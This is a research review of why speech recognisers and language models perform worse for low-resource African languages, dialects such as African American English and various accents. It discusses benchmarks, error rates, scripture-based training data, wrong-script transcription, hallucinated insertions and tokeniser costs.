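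Awobade and colleagues disclose that they work at Intron Health, which built the winning recogniser, Sahara-v2. They used their "best-performing model", presumably Sahara-v2, to flag recordings with unusually high error rates. People then listened to those recordings and removed the ones with bad audio or mismatched transcripts, which left about 90% of the samples. This could favour Sahara-v2, because a valid recording was more likely to be flagged if Sahara-v2 had transcribed it badly.

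The effect would be largest if all the removed recordings were valid, Sahara-v2 got every word in them wrong, and Omnilingual did as well on them as on the rest. Putting them back would then raise Sahara-v2's average to about 31%, nearly level with Omnilingual. The real effect was surely much smaller, since people checked each flagged recording. Sahara-v2 also led by almost seven points on the older test, which did not go through this filter.

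The paper describes numbers and names as a major source of error even for the best models. Sahara-v2 had a WER of 20% on sentences containing numbers and 23% on sentences containing names, compared with 16% on general speech. The other four recognisers did about as well on these sentences as on general speech. Omnilingual's largest version, for example, had a WER of 27% for numbers, 28% for names and 29% for general speech. These error rates are for whole sentences, so they don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong.

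### Languages that break the pattern

Languages with similar amounts of training speech can have very different error rates. In one of Keren and colleagues' experiments, Eloyi, a language of Nigeria, and Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, each had 7.6 hours of transcribed speech. The largest Omnilingual model had a CER of 38.9% for Eloyi and 5.6% for Dhivehi, even though Dhivehi has its own script. Puno Quechua, with 9.9 hours, had a CER of 1.3%. When the team trained a model for Eloyi alone, its CER for the language was still about 29% at best.

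Some whole groups of languages also break the pattern. The model's average CER was 2.0% for 83 languages of the Amazon basin, which are mostly small and have little digital text. That is lower than the average for languages with more than 50 hours. The low error rates are probably due largely to clean recordings of scripture, which dominate Meta's results by language group. *MoLGE* (2026), which proposes a different design for multilingual recognisers, also reports that languages with a medium amount of data sometimes have lower error rates than those with a lot.

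Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, fine-tuning three recognisers on matched amounts of speech in six African languages. One was MMS, Meta's earlier recogniser for more than 1,100 languages. The table gives its CER after the equivalent of 150 and 450 hours of training.

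| Language | 150 hours | 450 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 18% | 17% |
| Dholuo | 19% | 18% |
| Swahili | 26% | 25% |
| Kalenjin | 31% | 30% |
| Maasai | 36% | 36% |
| Somali | 37% | 36% |

MMS made twice as many errors in Somali as in Kikuyu after training on 150 hours of speech in each, and tripling the hours to 450 barely helped either language. But the experiment may understate the benefit of collecting more than 150 hours. The researchers had only 236 hours of Maasai, 280 of Swahili, 342 of Somali and 387 of Kalenjin, so they must have repeated some recordings to reach 450. They also trained only a small part of MMS, which may have limited how much it could learn.

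A second recogniser, Microsoft's Phi-4, kept improving on five of the six languages. Its character error rate (CER) for Dholuo, which had more than 450 hours available, fell from 26% to 17%. The choice of model mattered more than any difference between the languages. After training on 200 hours of Kikuyu, Phi-4 had a CER of 21% and Whisper 71%, partly because Whisper tends to get stuck repeating the same text.

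The first few hours probably make the most difference. *LoASR-Bench* (2026), which covers 25 languages from nine families, found substantially higher error rates for languages with less than one hour of data. After that, the content of the recordings becomes more important. *Monsoon* (2026), a project collecting spontaneous speech in 50 languages, cites earlier research in which recognisers trained on more speakers handled unfamiliar accents better, even when the total hours stayed the same. *The Limits of Data Scaling* (2025) advises collectors to seek varied speech rather than aim for an arbitrary number of hours.

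Noise does not seem to explain the gap. Keren and colleagues found that moderate background noise had little effect on their largest models, and that it harmed recognition no more for languages with little data than for others.

### Learning from scripture

Much of the available speech in small languages comes from recordings of the Bible and other religious texts, which religious organisations have made in an unusually large number of languages. One collection for MMS covers about 1,300 languages, according to *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026). *DONDO* (2026), which presents recognisers for 27 African language varieties, reports that developers choose these recordings because their licences generally allow research and the accompanying text is consistent and carefully proofread, which is valuable when a language has no other standardised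 body of writing.

Bible recordings are a poor match for everyday speech. A narrator reads complete sentences at a steady pace, in formal and often old-fashioned language, without hesitations, interruptions or slang. Often there is only one narrator. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* uses Bible recordings in 48 languages, with a single speaker for each. A recogniser trained on such recordings learns little about how voices differ, and its decoder learns to treat scriptural wording as likely.

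Keren and colleagues tested the effect of such narrow training by training one model only on their large collection of mostly religious readings and another on that collection plus several others. Neither model was trained on FLEURS, but both were trained on its languages. On FLEURS, the first model had a CER of 35.7% and the second had 21.0%. The second model was also trained on more hours of speech, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

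Other carefully prepared recordings can create the same false confidence. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on 12 hours of Fongbe, a language of Benin. Its WER was only 9.5% on recordings from curated collections, but when people rated its transcripts of YouTube audio, the average quality was 36.5 out of 100. A recogniser for Hausa scored 57.4, which the paper calls close to usable.

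The evidence from Ghana is less clear. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) attributes poor results on health conversations to the mismatch with religious speech, as the Bible is the largest transcribed source for the languages it covers. But the word error rates of its language-specific models overlap, at 54–75% on the Bible and 56–64% on the health recordings, so the models were inaccurate even on the kind of speech they were trained on.

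A fair comparison of read and spontaneous speech also has to use the same languages. In *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026), the largest Omnilingual model had an average WER of 52% on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages and 31% on read speech in six of them. In those six languages, the average on spontaneous speech was 37%, so most of the apparent difference came from the choice of languages.

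### Writing in the wrong script

Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe a language in another language's script. In *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, Rahman (2026) measured this in ten languages with ten models, including seven sizes of Whisper. The measure was the share of characters in each transcript that belonged to the expected script, ignoring spaces and punctuation. The average share was below 10% in 21 of the 100 combinations of model and language. Whisper accounted for 20 of these, and MMS had none. When Whisper large-v3, one of the newest versions, transcribed Malayalam, less than 1% of the characters were in Malayalam script.

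The decoder is a likely cause, because it chooses characters partly by what text usually looks like. If a model was trained on much more Hindi than Malayalam or Bengali, it may assign a higher probability to Devanagari, the script of Hindi, even when it has identified the sounds correctly. Larger versions of Whisper wrote Bengali and Malayalam in Devanagari. *WAXAL* (2026) found a similar failure in Amharic, with Whisper large-v3 using the wrong script for about half of the recordings.

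Word error rate (WER) does not show whether a transcript is in the wrong script. Whisper large-v2's WER of 113% for Bengali shows that its transcripts were bad, but not that they were in the wrong script. For Georgian, large-v2 and large-v3 both had WERs above 68%, but large-v2 wrote only 41% of its characters in the Georgian script, while large-v3 wrote 99.6%, so a Georgian reader could at least try to work out what large-v3 had written.

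A few transcripts in the wrong script can also distort an average CER. Keren and colleagues found that Omnilingual ASR's CER on Common Voice, a large collection of volunteers' recordings, fell from 11.8% to 7.9% when they gave the model the language and script to use. If a transcript in the wrong script has a CER of about 100%, using the wrong script in roughly one transcript in 25 would be enough to produce this difference.

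### Spelling, word structure and tone

Inconsistent spelling not only distorts error rates but also makes it harder for a model to learn. If half the transcripts spell a word one way and half another, the model has fewer examples of each spelling and no reliable way to choose between them. Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, describe this problem in Bambara, a major language of Mali. Not everyone has adopted its newest official spelling, and online texts mix old and new conventions, which splits an already small supply of data.

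Even a settled writing system can make recognition harder. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* found more errors in languages with more complex writing systems, such as those with more characters, but no clear relation between errors and the number of distinct speech sounds. This suggests that some errors that seem to come from mishearing a language come from the difficulty of writing it down.

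Word structure causes related problems. Bambara often joins words into compounds, and recognisers tend to put spaces inside them. The word for judicial power, "kiiritigɛfanga", may come out as "kiiritigɛ fanga". The extra space counts as two errors in WER, a substitution and an insertion. In one short Bambara recording, mistakes of this kind contributed to a WER of 86%, although the CER was only 6%. Languages that build long words from many parts also have very many word forms, and a small training set will contain only a fraction of them.

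Tone matters most when the spelling marks it, as in Yoruba, where a wrong accent mark can produce a different word. Kikuyu is also tonal, but its everyday spelling does not mark tone, so a recogniser can write a word correctly without identifying its tones.

These features often occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Muchai, Chege and colleagues link the high error rates for Maasai and Kalenjin to tone, complex word structure and vowel harmony, a rule that the vowels in a word must match. But MMS did as badly on Somali as on Maasai, and they describe Somali as non-tonal. They call their evidence a correlation and note that dialects, recording conditions and speaking style may also have contributed.

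### Code-mixing

Many people mix two languages within one conversation or sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. In Mali, Bambara speakers often use French words and phrases. A recogniser set to Bambara only may spell the French words as if they were Bambara. One that detects the language automatically may switch to French at the wrong moment. Some data collection projects exclude mixed speech, so models trained only on their recordings have no examples of it.

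Code-mixing plausibly causes many errors in daily use, but the large African tests do not measure how many. *PazaBench* leaves this for future work. *AfriVox-v2* uses online recordings that people selected by main language, so some probably contain a second language, but Awobade and colleagues give no separate error rate for mixed speech.

### A common test for Bambara

Until recently, most developers of Bambara speech recognisers published error rates on their own test recordings. These rates were hard to compare because one developer's recordings might be easier than another's. A developer's test recordings also tend to resemble the training data, so the published error rate can understate how often the recogniser makes mistakes with unfamiliar speakers or subjects.

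Diallo and colleagues made a common test from an hour-long studio recording of the Malian constitution in Bambara and ran 37 recognisers on it. The lowest WER was 46.8%. The table compares that result with some of the others.

| Recogniser | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Soloba v3, trained for Bambara | 46.8% | 16.0% |
| Djelia v2, trained for Bambara | 47.5% | 13.6% |
| MMS | 61.1% | 14.7% |
| Omnilingual ASR, largest version | 62.6% | 15.1% |
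| Whisper large-v3 | 121.1% | 75.1% |

Even on speech with almost no background noise and no French, the best recognisers got nearly half the words wrong. Their character error rates are much lower, and misplaced spaces account for part of the difference. MMS and Omnilingual are also close to the specialised models on this measure, and MMS is ahead of Soloba, so much of the specialised models' advantage seems to come from dividing text into words more accurately. Whisper had no Bambara in its training data, so its result is evidence that training on many other languages does not automatically carry over to a new one. It does not show how well Whisper would do after training on some Bambara.

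All the speech in the common test comes from one man reading the constitution, so it doesn't measure how well the recognisers handle women, regional dialects or conversation. Diallo and colleagues call it a best case because the sound is clean. They also expect it to be among the hardest tests for current systems, because the text is full of formal vocabulary and numbers and most models learned from simpler speech. Error rates in ordinary conversation could therefore be higher or lower. The team has ties to Djelia and RobotsMali, the organisations behind the eight highest-ranked models, but outsiders can check the ranking because the recordings and leaderboard are public.

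## Why do recognisers mishear dialects of languages they know well?

The best recognisers get about 4.4% of words wrong on common English tests, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. English has plenty of training data, so a shortage cannot explain why similar software makes far more errors for speakers of African American English (AAE). Pronunciation is part of the cause, and grammar probably is too. Researchers still disagree about how much each matters and how much of the measured gap comes from poor recordings.

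### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, using 2,141 clips from each group matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and the gap was large in all five systems. WER was above 50%, high enough to make a transcript useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

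To see whether dialect was responsible, a linguist counted features of AAE in 150 of the Black speakers' clips. The phrase "it done changed name", for example, has two features, "done" for a completed change and "name" without the plural "s". The table gives the number of features per 100 words and the median WER for each place.

| Place | Speakers | AAE features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
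| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 9 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 5 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not counted | 15% |

Black speakers in Rochester used few features of AAE, and their WER was close to that of white speakers in Sacramento. This is weak evidence, because it includes only 13 people from Rochester, but it fits the idea that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect itself. Black men also used more features of AAE than Black women and had a higher WER, at 41% compared with 30%.

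Recognisers of that period usually had an acoustic model, which matched audio to speech sounds, and a separate language model, which estimated how likely a sequence of words was. Koenecke and colleagues tried to work out which part caused the gap. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. For each, they calculated perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict:

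$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $P$ is the probability the model gave each word, given the words before it. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting each word was about as hard as choosing among 50 equally likely words. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' clips and 55 for the white speakers'. The Black speakers' words were therefore slightly easier to predict, probably in part because these speakers used fewer different words.

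The team then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said word for word, such as "and my mother was a". Averaged over the five systems, WER was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, about the same ratio as before. Since the words were identical, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible for the gap.

This test is good evidence that pronunciation alone can cause a gap. It cannot measure the effect of grammar, because it included only phrases that both groups had said, which excludes most phrases with grammar specific to AAE. The absolute gap was also smaller on these phrases, at 10 points instead of 16. Some of that drop is because short, common phrases are easier for everyone, but causes other than pronunciation may also contribute to the larger gap.

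### Recording quality as a rival explanation

The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004, while all the others were digital. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, were less sure. They ran a large version of Whisper on a later release of CORAAL, the same collection of AAE interviews. WER was 56% for Princeville and between 25% and 27% for two places in Georgia. They then found a documentary with similar interviews of Princeville residents, recorded on professional equipment. WER was 29% on 316 utterances from the film.

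The cassettes very likely made the results for Princeville look worse than they should have. But the two sets of recordings may differ in more than sound quality, because people can speak more formally for a film crew, and Li and colleagues say that speaking style needs further study. They also trained small language models on the transcripts from each place, and most of these models predicted Princeville's least well. Tape noise cannot affect a model trained only on transcripts, so the language in Princeville probably differs from the language in the other places.

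Cassettes cannot explain the results from Washington either. Koenecke and colleagues used digital recordings from 2016 for both Washington and Rochester, and Washington still had a much higher WER, along with about twice as many features of AAE. Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their study does not show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers comes from the equipment. The same doubt applies to other comparisons that take Black and white speakers from separate collections. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024), for example, acknowledges that recording quality and transcription practices may have contributed to its error rates.

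A better test would record both groups in one region under the same conditions. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. Each person read a list of words, each placed in the sentence "write ___ today". The table gives the WER of four commercial recognisers in 2022.

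| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

A gap remained on average, although IBM's system had none between African American and white speakers. Scott and colleagues report highly significant differences, but each group had only four people. If speakers' error rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 points or more. People reading a word list probably vary less than that, but four people are still too few to reveal much about a whole group.

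Fair-Speech, Meta's set of voice commands, has many more speakers. Herron and colleagues compared speakers in that set who differed only in ethnicity, and also found more errors for Black speakers. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found a gap between Black and white tutors, and think acoustic differences in their speech are the likely cause. Poor recordings probably inflated the gap found in 2020, especially in Princeville, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

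### The gap in 2026

In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues published Fair-Speech results for nine recognisers that anyone can download. The table lists six of them in order of WER for Black speakers.

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
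| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

The absolute gap fell by almost two thirds from wav2vec 2.0 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, while the ratio nearly doubled. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2020, because short commands to a phone are easier to recognise than interviews and may contain less AAE.

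Whisper large-v3 has almost the same word error rate (WER) for Black and white speakers, and the uncertainty ranges of the two rates overlap. The gap is small partly because the model has improved for Black speakers, with a WER little more than half that of the small version. But it is also small because the model does badly for white speakers. Its WER for them is higher than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's for Black speakers, and almost three times its own rate of 3.3% for Asian speakers.

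Another reason for caution is that Ginjala and colleagues report a WER of 11.4% for people aged 46 to 65 with Whisper large-v3, whereas Veliche and colleagues reported 3.7% for the same age group with a large version of Whisper. For people aged 31 to 45, the two teams' figures are almost identical. Whisper sometimes writes long stretches of text that nobody said, and a few such transcripts could explain the difference in the older group. If the speakers in those transcripts were mostly white, the errors would also make the racial gap look smaller than it is, but neither team tested this.

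The newest recognisers in the table, including Granite, Canary and Qwen3-ASR, use a pre-trained language model as their decoder. Ginjala and colleagues asked whether such a decoder, trained mostly on standard English, would make errors on AAE more common. They conclude that it does not widen racial gaps. They divided the highest WER of any ethnic group by the lowest, which gives 2.3 for Granite-Speech 8B and 3.1 for Whisper large-v3. But if only Black and white speakers are compared, Whisper large-v3 has the smallest ratio of all nine recognisers, and the three largest belong to recognisers with a pre-trained language model. The systems were also trained on different recordings, so the benchmark cannot isolate the decoder's effect on either measure.

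### Unfamiliar pronunciations

A recogniser trained mostly on speakers who pronounce "pen" and "pin" differently will tend to write "pin" when someone who pronounces them the same says "pen". Scott and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing the sounds people made with the usual pronunciation of the word the recogniser wrote. Many of the errors for African American speakers involved vowels. Errors were common on pairs such as "pen" and "pin", and on "cot" and "caught", which many of these speakers pronounced differently although many Americans do not.

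This method assumes that a recogniser writes the wrong word because it has confused two sounds, which may not be true of a modern system. The team checked 200 errors by ear and by looking at the audio signal, and found the expected pronunciation in about 85%. The paper also says that sound, not vocabulary or grammar, remains a primary source of bias. Its experiment cannot rule out vocabulary or grammar, because everyone read the same sentence.

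AAE speakers also often drop final consonants, saying "tes'" for "test". Many other English speakers do this in some contexts, but less often. In a study published in November 2026, Mojarad and Tang tested five recognisers on CORAAL interviews. For all five, the odds of getting such a word exactly right were between 1.2 and 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the last consonant.

Part of this difference may come from scoring. CORAAL's transcripts use standard spelling, so a recogniser that writes "tes" is marked wrong even when it has recorded the sound accurately. Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often produced such spellings, though they did not count them. Someone dictating a letter would still have to correct them.

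Mojarad and Tang also examined the encoders' output in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026). They trained small classifiers on the output for 6,760 words from CORAAL, about half of them with a dropped consonant. The classifiers detected with high accuracy whether a speaker had dropped the consonant.

A harder test used words ending in "nt" or "nd". When a speaker drops the last consonant, "want" and "hand" both end in an "n". The researchers trained a classifier on the encoder's output for that "n" alone, then tested it on fully pronounced words. The "n" still carried cues to the missing "t" or "d". An encoder can therefore retain information that would help restore the word, and the error may arise later, when the recogniser turns the encoder's output into text.

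The classifier may instead have learned to recognise words such as "want" and "hand" from their other sounds. An encoder's representation of each sound depends partly on the sounds around it, so its representation of the "n" may contain clues to the whole word. The researchers used different speakers for training and testing, but the same words could appear in both. Even if the cues do come from the consonant, the classifier's success doesn't show that the recogniser uses them.

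### Grammar that the decoder finds unlikely

A decoder trained mostly on standard English may assign a low probability to grammar that is specific to a dialect. Koenecke and colleagues measured GPT-2's perplexity on "he a pastor", a phrase one of their speakers had said, and on the standard "he's a pastor". It was 305 for the dialect phrase and 67 for the standard one. For "where they from", it was 570, which fell to 20 when "are" was added. The "s" in "he's" is short and easy to miss, so a decoder with similar probabilities could easily add it when the speaker left it out. The transcript would then read as standard English but wouldn't match what the speaker said.

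Mojarad and Tang's November 2026 study measured the effect of this feature by comparing utterances in which the speaker left out "is" or "are" with others in which the speaker used it. They made a similar comparison for dropped consonants. The table gives the increase in WER, in percentage points, for utterances with each feature. Kaldi is an older toolkit with separate acoustic and language models.

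| Recogniser | Overall WER | Missing "is" or "are" | Dropped consonant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | +11.7 | +0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | +13.0 | +2.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | +11.1 | +1.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 55.3% | +13.6 | +0.3 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 56.4% | +9.7 | +0.8 |

The missing verb had a large effect in every system. More training data or a larger model reduced overall WER but not this effect, which was slightly larger in the better versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Kaldi. When an utterance had both features, their effects roughly added up, and neither clearly made the other worse.

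One inserted verb per utterance could produce most of the increase of 10 to 14 points, because many utterances in conversation are short. If a speaker says eight words and the recogniser inserts an "is", WER rises by 12.5 points. This is a guess, since Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. The systems also did worse on other words when the verb was missing. The odds of getting a word like "test" exactly right were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in utterances with the verb present.

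The results for wav2vec 2.0 are hard to reconcile with the idea that a decoder "corrects" grammar. The versions tested had no separate language model and wrote letters directly from the encoder's output, yet the missing verb reduced their accuracy as much as it did for the other models. The encoder itself may have learned which words usually follow each other. Alternatively, people who leave out "is" may also use more of the other features of AAE in the same utterance. The researchers coded only two features, so part of the effect they attribute to the missing verb may come from features they didn't code.

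The table's comparison between grammar and sound is also less even than it looks, because people checked the coding of missing verbs by hand, whereas software decided whether a speaker had dropped a consonant. The software agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the words they checked and with another on 41%, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 60%. Labels this unreliable tend to hide a real effect, so dropped consonants may matter more than the study found.

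Frequency also matters. The clips that Koenecke and colleagues coded averaged 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation and 0.5 of AAE grammar, a ratio of about seven to one. A missing verb may cause more errors than a dropped consonant each time it occurs, but pronunciation could still cause most of the errors overall. This makes the 2020 and 2026 findings easier to reconcile.

A single error can also involve both sound and grammar. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Google's recogniser and Mozilla's DeepSpeech on more than 100 hours of African American English. Both made more errors on the habitual "be" than on other uses of "be", and more on the words next to it. A recogniser may write "be comin'" as "became", which turns a habit into a single past event.

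More recent evidence also suggests that recognisers rely heavily on familiar word sequences. Mojarad and Tang cite work by Magaro, Elbanna and colleagues (2026) in which Whisper large-v3 and two other recognisers did better than human listeners on coherent sentences, but only about matched them when the surrounding words were in random order. This reliance helps less when a speaker's grammar differs from that of most of the training text, and it can lead the recogniser to the wrong word.

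### Text that nobody spoke

Some recognisers also write fluent text with little or no connection to the recording, which researchers call hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues found many examples when they tested versions of Whisper on 511 recordings of Indian-accented English from Common Voice, and the largest version did worst.

| Whisper version | WER | Substituted words | Inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
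| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

Substitutions fell with each larger version, so large-v3 probably recognised the accent better than the other two. Its problem was that it inserted words that speakers hadn't said. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", and for one sentence about an army officer it wrote "the 1st day of" over and over. For speakers with American accents, only about 1% of words were insertions.

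A repeated phrase can add dozens of words to one transcript, so a few recordings could distort the average. Repetition accounted for 43% of the inserted words. Without it, large-v3's WER would have been about 15%, still higher than the medium version's. The five recognisers with pre-trained language models inserted far fewer words on the same recordings, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 7.8%.

An unfamiliar accent may give the decoder weaker evidence about what was said, making it rely more on which words usually follow one another. Experiments with damaged audio support part of this explanation. With 30% of the sound removed from Fair-Speech recordings, Whisper small inserted almost 52,000 words, 86% of them in repeating phrases. Such repetition was rare in wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model in its decoder.

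Recording conditions can change which accent a recogniser transcribes worst. Adding a little silence to the recordings roughly quadrupled Whisper small's WER for African accents but barely changed it for Canadian ones. With much more silence, large-v3's WER fell from 19% to about 15% for Indian accents but rose from 8% to 30% for speakers from England. A test on clean recordings could therefore miss a serious problem for people who pause a lot.

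### Other accents and other languages

AAE is the best-studied case, but dialects elsewhere cause similar errors. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025), cited by Mojarad and Tang, found that pronunciation accounted for most errors on the English of Newcastle, in the north of England, and local words and grammar for others. In Kannada, the best recogniser in *Vimarsha* had a WER three times as high in one district as in another, although the two sets of recordings may differ in more than dialect.

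*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these gaps narrowed as recognisers improved, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight datasets, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English. It shrank reliably over time in only two datasets. In one of those, which included the Irish speakers, it grew again with the last few releases.

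Most of the accents in these datasets belong to people who learned English as a second language, so the study provides less evidence about native dialects. The sequence of systems is also mixed, and Meta did not build the last one, Omnilingual ASR, to be the best at English. A customer who chose the most accurate product each year might have seen steadier progress than the sequence shows.

Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. The technical reports for these recognisers describe 61 evaluations on English datasets, and only 12 considered different accents. A developer who tests mainly on standard American speech will notice if a new version gets worse at it, but may not notice if it gets worse at understanding people with Irish or Vietnamese accents.

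Balancing the training data across dialects may not be enough to equalise error rates. Irish, for example, has three main dialects. Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023), cited by Mojarad and Tang, trained a recogniser on a balanced mix of them, but it still did better on some than on others.

Results for Dutch are more encouraging. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine recent recognisers from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three they had trained themselves. For most of these, a speaker's proficiency in Dutch or a severe speech impairment affected accuracy more than demographic or social background did. Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already covers demographic and social variation well. That may be too optimistic, because an effect smaller than that of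 a severe speech impairment can still be large enough to annoy users. They also found that companies' updates did not always improve accuracy for these groups or narrow the gaps between them.

Some speech is hard for people to understand too. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on recordings of children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners overall, and better in some cases. One of Google's systems was the most accurate.

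Huisman and colleagues call these results preliminary. The recognisers scored differently on the clips that people heard than on the full test sets, so other clips might have led to a different conclusion. The choice of listeners also matters. Someone from Amsterdam may find Flemish harder to follow than someone from Ghent would. If so, a recogniser that only matches the listener from Amsterdam would still make more mistakes than the people a Flemish speaker talks to every day.

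## Why do language models write worse in languages with little text?

A generation gap is a difference in quality between the text or synthetic speech that a model produces in one language or dialect and in another. The best-supported explanation for gaps in written text is that some languages make up only a tiny share of the training data. Tokenisers that cut a language's words into many pieces make a model slower and more expensive to use in that language, and may make the language harder to learn. Developers do most of their later training in English and a few other large languages, and what a model learns in one language carries over unevenly to others.

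### A small share of the training text

In August 2026, Burkert and colleagues published a test of how well 53 models preserve meaning in translation. Each model translated the same English sentences into 29 languages, then translated its own output back into English in a separate request. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared the result with the original and scored it from 1 to 5, which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows some average scores for the 50 hardest sentences across all the models, old and new.

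| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61% | 0.87 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| Maltese | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Cusco Quechua | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

A score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the original scale, where 2 means a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of a language's share of pages was 0.86. The correlation was about as strong within the Indo-European languages and within the rest, so models doing better with relatives of English cannot be the whole explanation.

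Maltese scored far above the trend. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which gives it institutional support and a supply of carefully translated text. If so, a modest amount of good text can partly make up for a small presence on the web.

A shortage of text probably affects rare expressions most. An idiom that occurs once in every million words would appear about a million times in a trillion words of English training text, but an equally common idiom would appear only ten times in ten million words of a small language. Models need less text to learn basic word order, because almost every sentence is an example of it.

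Badhe and colleagues describe a related problem with rare facts. A model can often reduce its training error more by predicting a common, generic continuation than by learning the rare correct one. The same should happen with rare expressions, which would produce text that reads smoothly but sounds odd to a native speaker.

### Words cut into many pieces

Many tokenisers start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, as their tokens. During training, they repeatedly merge the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Common English words soon become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

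Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in professional translations of the same text. GPT-5's tokeniser used an average of 1.22 tokens per word in English and 1.91 in Akan, a language of Ghana. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) includes the sentence "Today is Nin's first day of school", which in Akan is "Ɛnnɛ ne sukuu da a ɛdi kan a Nin wɔ". At those averages, the seven English words would take roughly 9 tokens and the ten Akan words roughly 19. A tokeniser might keep "school" whole but split "sukuu" into "suk" and "uu".

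| | English | Akan |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 7 | 10 |
| Estimated tokens | 9 | 19 |
| Price of writing a million such sentences | $85 | $191 |
| Relative writing time | 1 | 2.2 |
| Sentences that fit in 128,000 tokens | 15,000 | 6,700 |

The price assumes $10 per million tokens of output, which Somide lists for GPT-5 in June 2026. Writing time rises with the number of tokens because the model produces them one at a time. The last row matters because a model can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, a limit called its context window. With a less efficient tokeniser, less text fits in that window, so the start of a conversation or document drops out sooner.

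Somide reports a ratio of only 1.57 for Akan because the study compares tokens per word. That ratio equals the extra cost only if both versions have the same number of words, and here the Akan sentence has three more. For languages with long words, the ratio overstates the extra cost. Zulu takes 2.26 times as many tokens per word as English, but if a Zulu translation had two thirds as many words, it would take only 1.5 times as many tokens. Somide's prices for individual languages are therefore rough.

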